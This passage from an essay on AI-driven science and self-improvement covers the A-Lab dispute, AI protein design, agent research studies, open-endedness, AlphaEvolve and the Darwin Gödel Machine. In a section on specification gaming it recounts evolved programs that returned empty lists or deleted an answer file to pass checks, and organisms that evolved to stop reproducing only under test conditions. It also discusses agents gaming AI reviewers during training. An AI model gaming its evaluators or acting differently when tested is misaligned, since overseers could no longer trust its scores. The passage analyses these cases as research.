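5. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, an algorithm uses the results to propose another recipe. The loop then returns to step 3.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days and, by the corrected count, made 36 of its 57 targets. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36. The feedback loop produced the other six, which the first recipes had not produced at all.

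The loop learns which ingredients react with each other on the way to the target. One target, a calcium iron phosphate, formed poorly because the ingredients first turned into two stable compounds that had little tendency to react further. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that left almost ten times as much energy for the final reaction, and the yield rose by about 70%. The A-Lab can also skip recipes when it predicts that the ingredients will form intermediates it has already tested, which cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%.

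Physical tests can also expose errors in a simulation that a search relying on the simulation alone would miss. Every attempt to make one lanthanum manganese oxide instead produced another, which chemists already knew how to make but the calculations had rated as highly unstable. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that the calculation was probably wrong.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

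The original version of the A-Lab paper reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the products and concluded that none was new.

Their main objection was that the calculations gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. A version with this disorder may be a material that chemists have known for years, and X-rays can't always distinguish it from the ordered one. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable, and objected to looking only for evidence that the target was present, because a mixture of known compounds may match a powder's X-ray pattern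 as well as the new compound does, or better.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab group, conceded in a reply quoted by VentureBeat that "a human can perform a higher-quality [X-ray diffraction] refinement on these samples." In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant the compounds were new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 by hand and called 4 inconclusive.

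The two groups still disagree about what some of the powders contain, partly because they use different definitions. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material. The A-Lab is therefore still good evidence that a machine can plan and improve syntheses without much help, but not that it discovered 41 materials. The furnaces ran real chemical reactions, which meets the requirement in Szabo's argument, but the evaluator also had to interpret the X-ray data, and this interpretation was the weakest part of the evaluation.

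### Time in the laboratory

Robot laboratories remove the need for an accurate simulation, but they are slow. The A-Lab averaged about 21 recipes a day. Koza's search for a lowpass filter went through about 21 million candidates, which would take the A-Lab about 2,800 years.

More equipment would allow more tests at once. Koza's run lasted 32 generations of 640,000 candidates each, and a furnace in the A-Lab holds eight samples. If each round took a day, 80,000 such furnaces could test a full generation per round and finish in about a month. But adding furnaces could not shorten a round, since each sample spends four hours at its highest temperature, plus the time to heat up and cool down. Szymanski and colleagues thought some of their failed syntheses needed longer heating. Two more targets formed when people reground the powders and heated them to higher temperatures.

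A cleverer machine could still save time by choosing better experiments, as Eve did and as the A-Lab did when it ruled out recipes by inference. How much time this could save is unknown and probably varies greatly between fields. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower progress in biology, compared with mathematics or physics, to this dependence on laboratory work.

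### One protein design in nine

In protein design, an imperfect simulation and a physical test can work together. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. One task was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do.

*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional protein shapes. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped select the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (about 11%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a 19% success rate, although in a separate experiment.

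In a second test, GPT-6 rewrote parts of proteins that already bound a target. Roughly two thirds of the redesigned proteins still bound it, including 128 of 182 nanobodies (small antibodies) and 179 of 272 antibody fragments. Changing a working protein while preserving its function is evidently much easier than designing one from scratch.

In an earlier post about its work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI wrote that computer-only evaluations of protein models "are often of limited value". The 11% success rate supports this, since about nine in ten of the designs that seemed good enough to test failed. The newest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% on a computer benchmark for protein structures, but nobody knows yet whether it will also do better in the laboratory.

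A poor computer evaluator can still save a great deal of work. Suppose that 1 design in 100 would bind, and that a screening program passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 designs, it passes 90 that bind and 990 that don't. Most of the designs it passes don't bind, but the laboratory now needs to test only 12 designs for each success instead of 100. Incomplete simulations can therefore help a laboratory choose which designs to test, so Szabo was too pessimistic when he called their results usually useless. But the laboratory must still test the designs that pass, and the program may have rejected the best ones.

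### Winning on the score alone

An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many others, collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised them. In several accounts, candidates earned high scores without doing what the researchers wanted.

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed across the ground. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly made them fast. Sims had to let the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

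Westley Weimer's system, GenProg, evolved repairs for faulty software. One faulty program was supposed to sort lists, and the evaluator tested whether the output was in order. GenProg found a repair that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another case, the evaluator compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. The winning program deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison found no difference.

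Charles Ofria wanted to prevent simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested mutants in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved not to reproduce when they received the test environment's distinctive inputs, and they kept reproducing quickly everywhere else.

Random variation occasionally produced a candidate that exploited a gap between the score and the goal, and selection kept it because it scored well, so none of these programs needed a concept of cheating. The Eurisko heuristic that gained credit for other heuristics' discoveries survived in the same way. The collection shows that such failures occur in many kinds of system, but not how common they are, because its contributors chose memorable cases.

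A more powerful search makes the problem worse. If one candidate in a million triggers a bug that gives a perfect score, a search through 1,000 candidates will almost certainly miss it, but a search through 21 million will probably find it about 21 times. Smaller errors also inflate the winner's score. Suppose each score is the candidate's real quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve of the same width. On average, half of the winner's apparent lead over the typical candidate is error, however many candidates there are. In this case, a longer search still finds better candidates, but the score exaggerates the improvement by a larger amount.

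People can fix a flaw once they see it, as Sims did with creatures that fell over. This works less well when they can't judge the result themselves.

### What reviewers measured in The AI Scientist

Research is hard to score because much of it is deciding what is worth doing. One approach is to submit machine-written papers to the same reviewers who judge human work. Sakana AI did this with The AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, runs experiments and writes the paper. Sakana submitted three papers by the system's second version for blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

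In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that such an acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Reviewers also have only a few hours and aren't expected to check every technical detail. They judge whether a manuscript looks like acceptable research, which is related to but different from whether its findings are correct and important.

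Submitting several papers raises the chance that at least one is accepted. If three weak papers each have a one in four chance, that chance is 58%. Sakana's result still showed that a program could write a paper that passed for adequate workshop research, which would have surprised most people a few years earlier. ACL 2025, a major language-technology conference, later accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi for its main proceedings. Humans helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

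### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues tried a more demanding evaluator. They gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, and the original authors graded the agents' work. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the input data for a model that works with tables no longer resembles its training data.

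Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to the ones the graders had started with.

Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion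 "a huge leap".

The agents used AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model calls unspent.

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections should not have changed their views much. The agents' engineering surprised them more, because nine of the eleven who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

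### How much the rejections show

Two papers are a very small sample, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The graders knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. They also had much less time than the original authors, although the unspent money suggests more resources would not have helped much.

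Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclose this and have released the reviews and much of the other material so others can check their interpretation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team in future studies.

A reader of that essay objected that the experiment tested the software around the model as much as the model. That software partly determines how well an agent keeps track of time, calls in reviewers and decides when work is good enough. The objection matters for forecasts because better software might arrive within months. Kirgis and colleagues had already repeated the experiment on the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and most of the same failures recurred. That agent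 did find a suitable real-world dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The result is useful evidence against the objection, though it comes from one run on one question.

The study also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited, and stronger models have appeared since. The results are good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 were much better at carrying out research than at directing it, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

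### Can the range of scored problems grow?

People who expect rapid progress can reply that Szabo treated the range of problems computers can score as nearly fixed, when machines themselves are expanding it. Proof checkers are the clearest example. A computer can check an attempted proof once it is written formally, as with part of OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication. Language models make proof checkers much more useful because they can write formal proofs that people would find tedious to write.

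Even with a proof checker, people must confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. They must also judge whether the result is important, because the checker accepts any valid proof, even of a trivial fact.

The reply relies on learned judges, models trained to assess work as an expert would, to decide which results matter. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives them some support, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One AI reviewer wrote of the data paper that a failure of six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's criticism. If such judgments are reliable, developers could use them as a score to train agents to do better research, and Kirgis and colleagues think this could bring quick progress.

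They also explain that nobody can conclude that yet, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The internal reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and one external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. The agents gave this favourable verdict too much weight. Training against such a judge would reward whatever it scores too highly, much as GenProg's evaluator rewarded empty lists. A fair test would include both good and bad papers, and would check whether the judge stays accurate after agents have trained to raise its scores.

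Kirgis and colleagues found no significant manipulation of results in the agents' logs, and the agents tended to drop attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. But nobody had trained the agents against their reviewers, so the study doesn't show how such training would affect their behavior.

The self-improvement claim depends most on how much of AI research can be scored automatically. Agents already beat expert results at tasks such as training small language models faster, which can be scored on time and accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress on tasks like these but doubt that it will lead to explosive progress overall, since unscored work could hold back the rest (an instance of Amdahl's law). Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores.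 If most of it consists of raising scores, agents could greatly speed up AI development while remaining poor judges of which questions to ask.

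## Whether evolutionary runs keep producing new things

Even with a perfect evaluator, a search can run out of things to find. The speed claim needs continuing improvements, so it matters whether artificial evolution keeps producing them or stops. Researchers call the capacity to keep producing new and more complex things *open-endedness*. Life on Earth appears to have had it for billions of years. Stanley, Lehman and Soros point out in *Open-endedness* (2017) that even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms soon exhaust their search space. Yampolskiy remarks that scientists would run an evolutionary algorithm indefinitely if it kept producing results, but nobody does.

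### Two definitions

The older way of measuring open-endedness comes from artificial life, the field that simulates evolving organisms. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) attach a counter to each component of an evolving system, such as a genotype (a genetic sequence) or a family of animals in the fossil record. The counter rises by one each time step the component exists, on the assumption that useful components last.

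Suppose a population has four genotypes, aged 10, 6, 3 and 1. Its diversity is the number of genotypes, 4, and its total activity is the sum of their ages, 20. Some genotypes last by luck, so the researchers also run a "shadow" population with the same births and deaths but randomly chosen parents. If genotypes in the shadow population rarely reach age 3, one that has just reached it in the real population counts as a new adaptation. When new adaptations keep appearing, evolution is *unbounded* if total activity grows without limit and *bounded* if it levels off.

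Bedau and his co-authors found unbounded growth in the fossil record but not in Echo, a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra, another simulated world, did not show unbounded growth either.

Then an artificial system, Geb, passed the test. Geb is a grid of 400 squares where agents with evolving neural networks move, fight and reproduce. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon criticized the test, corrected its use of the shadow population, and found that Geb still passed. But each agent's network could have at most 20 nodes, so the growth in Geb was not in the size of the networks. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that also passed, and called their success "underwhelming". The test evidently misses something, though *Evolved Open-Endedness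 in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still defends it as the best method available. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that the field has no full consensus on a definition of open-ended evolution.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by its effect on an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce next. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's average error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended if its output is both:

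- *novel*: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*);
- *learnable*: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

In other words, something harder to predict is always still to come, but studying the past always helps you predict it. A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once you know it is static, no later picture is harder to predict than the last. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it fails the second, because studying the old channels doesn't help you predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended to an engineering student but not to a mouse, which can't learn from them, or to an alien who already knows everything about aircraft.

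Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, since a system that beats people at a wide range of tasks must also beat them at finding new knowledge. Like Good's argument, this follows largely from the definition and leaves open whether anyone can build such a system. They also argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data is not open-ended, because it would eventually stop surprising an observer who had learned the same data. But no person has learned all that data, and the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 surprised mathematicians, who could then study and learn from them. The definition of open-endedness allows for this, because a system can be open-ended for a particular observer up to some time horizon.

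Neither definition requires new things to appear at any particular rate. If each surprise took ten times as long as the one before, the output could still be novel and learnable forever. An open-ended process can therefore keep slowing down for as long as it runs, so even proving that a process is open-ended would not settle the claim about speed.

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra without the usual kind of evaluator, so the only measure of a program's success was how many copies it left. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes starting it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Its copies spread through a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, and random errors altered some of the copies. When the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly old or faulty ones.

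New kinds of program evolved that Ray had not designed. Parasites appeared within a few million instructions of running time. They had only 45 instructions and lacked the code for copying themselves, so they ran a neighbour's. A single mutation could produce a parasite by causing a program to treat its middle as its end. Some hosts evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved a way around it. Next came programs that took over the parasites' processor time, then groups of programs that could reproduce only next to one another, and finally 27-instruction cheaters that exploited the groups.

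In the longest runs, programs stayed close to their original length for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to lengths of about 400 to 800. The dominant sizes kept changing within that range, but Ray never saw a community evolve substantially larger programs.

Longer programs were not necessarily more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated each program's complexity by how much of its code affected its interactions with other programs. The 80-instruction ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions of running time had a complexity of about 34. Complexity did not increase over the whole run of 6 billion instructions.

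*The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* reports further runs without open-ended growth in complexity, but questions whether single organisms are the right thing to measure. Over the last 540 million years, Earth's ecosystems have clearly become more complex, but there is little clear evidence that individual organisms have. Tierra's early succession of parasites and cheaters was also a change in its ecosystem, so measuring individual programs could understate what Tierra produced.

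### Avida and the value of easier steps

In Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, programs can earn extra processing time by performing logic functions. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, rewarded nine of these functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, and EQU needs at least five NANDs, correctly combined with other instructions. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

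Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, repeated the experiment with a different arrangement. They gave no extra reward for harder functions but added parasites to half of the populations. The two experiments together give five conditions:

| Rewards | Parasites | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine functions, harder ones more | No | 23 of 50 |
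| The same, minus one or two easier functions | No | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | No | 0 of 50 |
| All nine functions, equally | No | 0 of 50 |
| All nine functions, equally | Yes | 17 of 50 |

EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two easier functions the researchers left unrewarded, so no particular one was necessary. But when they rewarded none of the easier functions, EQU never evolved in any of the 50 populations. With that many populations, they could easily have missed a success rate of a few per cent, but not one near 46%.

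Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the result by rewarding intermediate steps, and replied that evolution by small steps requires those steps to be useful. This is a good answer for biology, but it matters for forecasts about machines that people wrote the list of rewards. Once a population could perform all nine functions on the list, evolving another function brought no further reward.

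POET, a system from 2019, pairs each simulated agent with a terrain and evolves the two together, looking for terrains hard enough to separate good agents from bad. It sometimes moves agents to a different terrain. According to Hughes and colleagues, agents trained this way eventually solve terrains that can't be solved by training on them directly. But POET can describe only certain kinds of terrain, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to plateau once its agents can cross all of them.

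### Why runs level off

When an evolutionary run stops producing new things, researchers mostly suspect three causes: an environment that stays the same, a representation that can't express anything further, and too little computing power. They could tell these apart by changing one at a time and checking whether the run still stops at the same point.

Zaman and colleagues studied the effect of the environment in a version of Avida where a parasite can infect a host only if both perform the same function, so a host can escape by switching to another. The parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, which made the hosts' earlier switches ineffective and pushed them towards harder functions. Hosts became more complex than without parasites even when the researchers stopped the parasites from evolving or replayed the parasite populations of an earlier run, so a difficult or changing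 environment helped. They became most complex with parasites that could evolve in response to them.

Even so, a host that performs EQU has no harder function to switch to. The rules of the simulated world set this limit, so parasites could push the hosts up to it but not past it. Testing for such a limit requires enlarging what the system can express. DeepMind did this with AdA, an agent that learned tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training. A larger neural network and more tasks each allowed the agent to handle a wider range of situations, so it apparently had two limits at once. This complicates the tests, because someone who removes only one limit may see little change and wrongly conclude that that limit did not matter.

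Too little computing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Ray's longest run covered 2.86 billion instructions, and his larger machines executed about a million per minute, so it lasted roughly two days. Standish acknowledged that complexity might take much longer to build up than his run lasted. But the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more genotypes on average (21.5 million) than those rewarded for everything (12.2 million). Both numbers are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10^70 possible genotypes of the ancestor's length, so a somewhat longer run would probably not have helped.

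In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical flasks of sugar solution, and they have been evolving in the laboratory ever since. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the flasks all along. Over the first 50,000 generations the bacteria kept getting fitter, though the gains slowed rather than accelerated, and a curve without a ceiling fitted the measurements better than a curve with one. A constant environment therefore doesn't have to stop evolution, at least in organisms made of real chemistry, which offers far more possibilities than nine logic functions.

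Comparisons with the whole history of life are less reliable because, as Standish points out, the observation selection effect also applies to growing complexity. Perhaps most biospheres level off at the stage of microbes, in which case Tierra's plateau would be normal and Earth's growth in complexity would be unusual.

### Searching without an objective

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman instead blame the practice of giving a search a fixed objective. They argue that the steps leading to an important discovery often don't resemble it. A search that selects for fast walking will throw away the beginnings of wings, because they don't make anything walk faster.

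Their alternative, novelty search, ignores performance and selects whatever behaves differently from everything the search has already produced. They tried it on simulated two-legged robots that could not walk at first. The robots evolved to walk, and Stanley and colleagues report that their gaits were significantly better on average than those from a search that selected for walking.

Avida provides some independent support. Populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it. In one of the successful populations, the mutation just before EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half, and when Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected the mutation and lost this route to EQU.

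But the successful populations also had fixed objectives. They differed from the unsuccessful ones in having easier objectives as well. Koza's filters and AlphaEvolve's records likewise came from searches with a fixed score. Stanley and Lehman's argument is most convincing for distant goals, where the score doesn't show progress until the search is close to the goal.

The main objection to novelty search is that new behaviour is easy to produce. A simulated robot, for example, can twitch in new ways almost forever. Stanley and colleagues accept this, and say that such methods stop producing anything interesting within days because the number of interesting ways to walk is limited. A search without an objective therefore still needs a filter, and in novelty search people provide one by deciding which differences in behaviour count.

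One filter is a minimal criterion, a threshold that every candidate must meet to reproduce. Stanley and Jonathan Brant used it to evolve mazes together with robots that solve them, and each population set the threshold for the other. Stanley and colleagues imagine that after a billion years this might produce mazes the size of the solar system, but they say it is unclear whether that would be open-ended in the sense they care about, since the results would still be mazes. They think the strongest form of open-endedness must also create new kinds of problems, as trees created an opportunity for giraffes.

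People can also act as the filter. On the website Picbreeder, visitors chose which computer-generated images would breed, and the collection branched out into pictures resembling insects, animals and faces. This method works, but its speed is limited by how quickly people can look at pictures.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

A language model can judge what is interesting much faster than a person can. Hughes and colleagues argue that models have learned from their training text what people find interesting, so they can both propose variations and choose which to pursue. The paper cites early experiments in which models selected training tasks this way.

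One could test whether this removes the plateau by running the same system for a long time, once with a model as judge and once with an older measure of novelty, and having people assess what each run produced. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a computer's memory. The model first evolved a program that could beat a given opponent, and repeated rounds of evolution then produced an arms race. The programs tended to converge on a single general-purpose behaviour, even though changing opponents and a programming language that can express any computation should have made the setting favourable. They may still have been getting better at fighting, but they were not branching out as living things do. Because battles decided which programs won, the experiment tests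 language models as a source of variation, not as judges.

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still says that complexity usually plateaus in artificial evolution, though it relies on a judgment from 2019. Gideoni and colleagues call the search in current code-evolution systems "confined" because people set the formulation of the problem.

A model may also only postpone the plateau, because its criteria for what is interesting are fixed once training ends. A long search could exhaust the possibilities that meet those criteria, just as it exhausts a fixed set of terrains. Developers can retrain or replace the model, as they can in code evolution, but then progress no longer comes from the search alone.

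GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* announces early funding of $650 million for a company that plans to reach superintelligence through open-ended algorithms. Its founders include Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the paper by Hughes and colleagues, and Jeff Clune, a co-author of the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying agent that keeps an archive of its earlier versions as possible stepping stones. The investment indicates that some well-informed people expect the approach to work, but it isn't evidence that the plateau has been overcome.

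### From closed worlds to open ones

Tierra and Avida were closed worlds whose designers fixed the rules and size at the start, and nothing new came in afterwards. Tierra's plateau, like Eurisko's stalling, is therefore only weak evidence against the speed claim. It is stronger evidence against the idea that variation and selection will produce unlimited progress by themselves.

Opening a simulation to the outside world is not enough to keep it producing new things either. Ray later built a version of Tierra that ran across the Internet, hoping that real networks would provide the complexity his simulation lacked. Standish reports that Ray's team got multicellular programs to persist despite mutations, but not to become more complex.

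Language models can use much more of what they encounter. They start with a large part of recorded human knowledge and keep receiving new problems, data and experimental results from outside. The limits that stopped POET and Avida therefore apply to them only weakly, although a system that relies on outside inputs must also wait for them, as the A-Lab did.

A process can surpass humans even if it eventually levels off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained by playing against itself in a world as closed as Tierra's, and it became better than any human player. Go has a limited number of positions, so improvement must eventually stop, but that limit turned out to be above the best human play. For Good's prediction, the level a process reaches matters more than whether it stops improving.

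## Systems that improve their own methods

The self-improvement claim is that machines will improve the methods that produce them. AlphaGo surpassed every human player without doing this. People wrote the algorithm that trained it, and nothing it learned about Go changed that algorithm.

Discussions of such machines often run together three kinds of improvement. Take a program that evolves antennas:

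- If it finds a better antenna, it has improved its *product*.
- If it finds a way to make the antenna simulator run faster, it has improved a *tool*, and every later run can test more candidates.
- If it gets better at finding such speedups, perhaps by recording which changes to the simulator have worked, it has improved its *ability to improve*.

Finding a better antenna doesn't help a program with its next search. A faster simulator helps with every later antenna search, but it doesn't make the program better at designing simulators. Good's prediction requires each generation of machines to be better than the last at making improvements.

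A faster way to multiply matrices is a product of AlphaEvolve, but it also improves one of AlphaEvolve's tools if Google uses it to train the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on. Testing whether a system has become better at improving programs requires a separate comparison, in which the old and new versions get the same program and the same number of attempts, and researchers measure how much each version improves it.

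### Evolving the rules of evolution

In 1987 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to itself. In Koza's runs, people fixed the rules for crossover and mutation in advance. In Schmidhuber's proposal these rules are programs too, so a second evolutionary process can vary them and keep the ones that lead to better results. A third process could vary the second's rules in the same way, and so on.

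Szabo thought this was useless, because each set of rules needs its own test run. Koza's search for a lowpass filter tested about 21 million circuits, so comparing 1,000 sets of rules with one full run each would mean testing about 21 billion. If the winning rules halved the work of a run, it would take another 2,000 runs to save as much work as the search had used. A reliable comparison would need several runs for each set, because luck affects every run. Adding a level that compared 1,000 ways of searching for rules would multiply the work by a thousand again.

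Evolving a search procedure therefore takes a lot of computation, but it can still be useful. The computation matters less if many later runs benefit from it, or if a short test can predict the result of a full run.

In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed a way to avoid test runs. His Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite all of its own code. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, it makes a change once its proof searcher has proved that the change increases expected utility, a measure of how well the program will achieve its goals. The program contains a formal description of its own code and of the computer it runs on. It must prove that switching to the new code now is better than continuing to search for something better. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine can replace it too.

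If its formal description is accurate, a Gödel machine never makes a change whose expected effect is harmful. But proofs are rarely available for useful changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to an AI agent that writes software. The tool sounds helpful, but its effect depends on the model's training and the task. A tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another, so in practice someone has to test it. Szabo's objection therefore applies here too, though it matters least for the parts of a system that are easy to test.

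### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

A kernel is a small routine that carries out one of the heavy calculations on a chip. Kernels suit code evolution because an evaluator can time one without training a whole model. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's edits, and AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

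These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating that time entirely would have saved no more than that. Training compute is growing 3.6 times a year, which makes a 1% saving equal to about three days of growth. The saving matters to a company with Google's computing bills, but it would change a forecast only slightly.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to a circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip, and the new circuit passed checks that it still worked correctly. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, describes the work on circuits as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". *AlphaEvolve*, the update on the system's first year, reports that Google now uses it regularly to optimize the design of the next generation of TPUs. The system also found better cache replacement policies, which decide what to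 discard when fast memory is full, in two days, when this had previously taken people months.

The three-way distinction sorts AlphaEvolve's results like this:

| Result | Reported gain | What it improved |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packings and other mathematical records | New best values | Product |
| Data storage in Google's Spanner database | 20% less redundant writing | Product |
| Scheduling of tasks in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing recovered | Tool, shared with the rest of Google |
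| Matrix kernel for Gemini | Training time down 1% | Tool |
| Circuits for new TPUs | No figure published | Tool |

The scheduling figure comes from Google Cloud. None of these results changed how AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs, builds its prompts or decides what to keep. They could only indirectly improve its ability to improve. If Google uses the time it saves for further training, the next Gemini may be a little better and may then write better edits. That loop depends on decisions by Google's engineers, and it can't repeat faster than new models and chips appear.

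Szabo accepted that machines improve their tools in this way. He pointed out that computers had been helping to improve later computers for decades, since the first compilers and circuit-design programs, without causing runaway improvement. But a program now finds some of the improvements itself, including a circuit that Dean called counterintuitive.

A system can produce large speedups without improving itself. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a similar system at Meta writes kernels that run 1.2 to 17 times as fast as baselines in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and that it cut development time from weeks to hours. But those kernels train and run models that make recommendations and select advertisements, and improving those models doesn't lead to better kernels. The 1% saving on Gemini is far smaller, but it benefits the model that does the editing.

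### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies code evolution to the program that does the editing. Its candidates are coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and the Python code around it, which determines the agent's tools, instructions and way of working. The run begins with a single agent that has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round then goes like this:

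1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's records from a coding benchmark serve as the basis for proposing one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
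5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best score on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in existing software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. This was comparable to the best human-designed, open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. One useful change let an agent view specific lines and replace specific text, while the original tool handled only whole files. Another had the agent attempt a task several times and then used a model to choose the best attempt.

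On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to evaluate the agents during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Chance may explain part of the difference. Selection also favours agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

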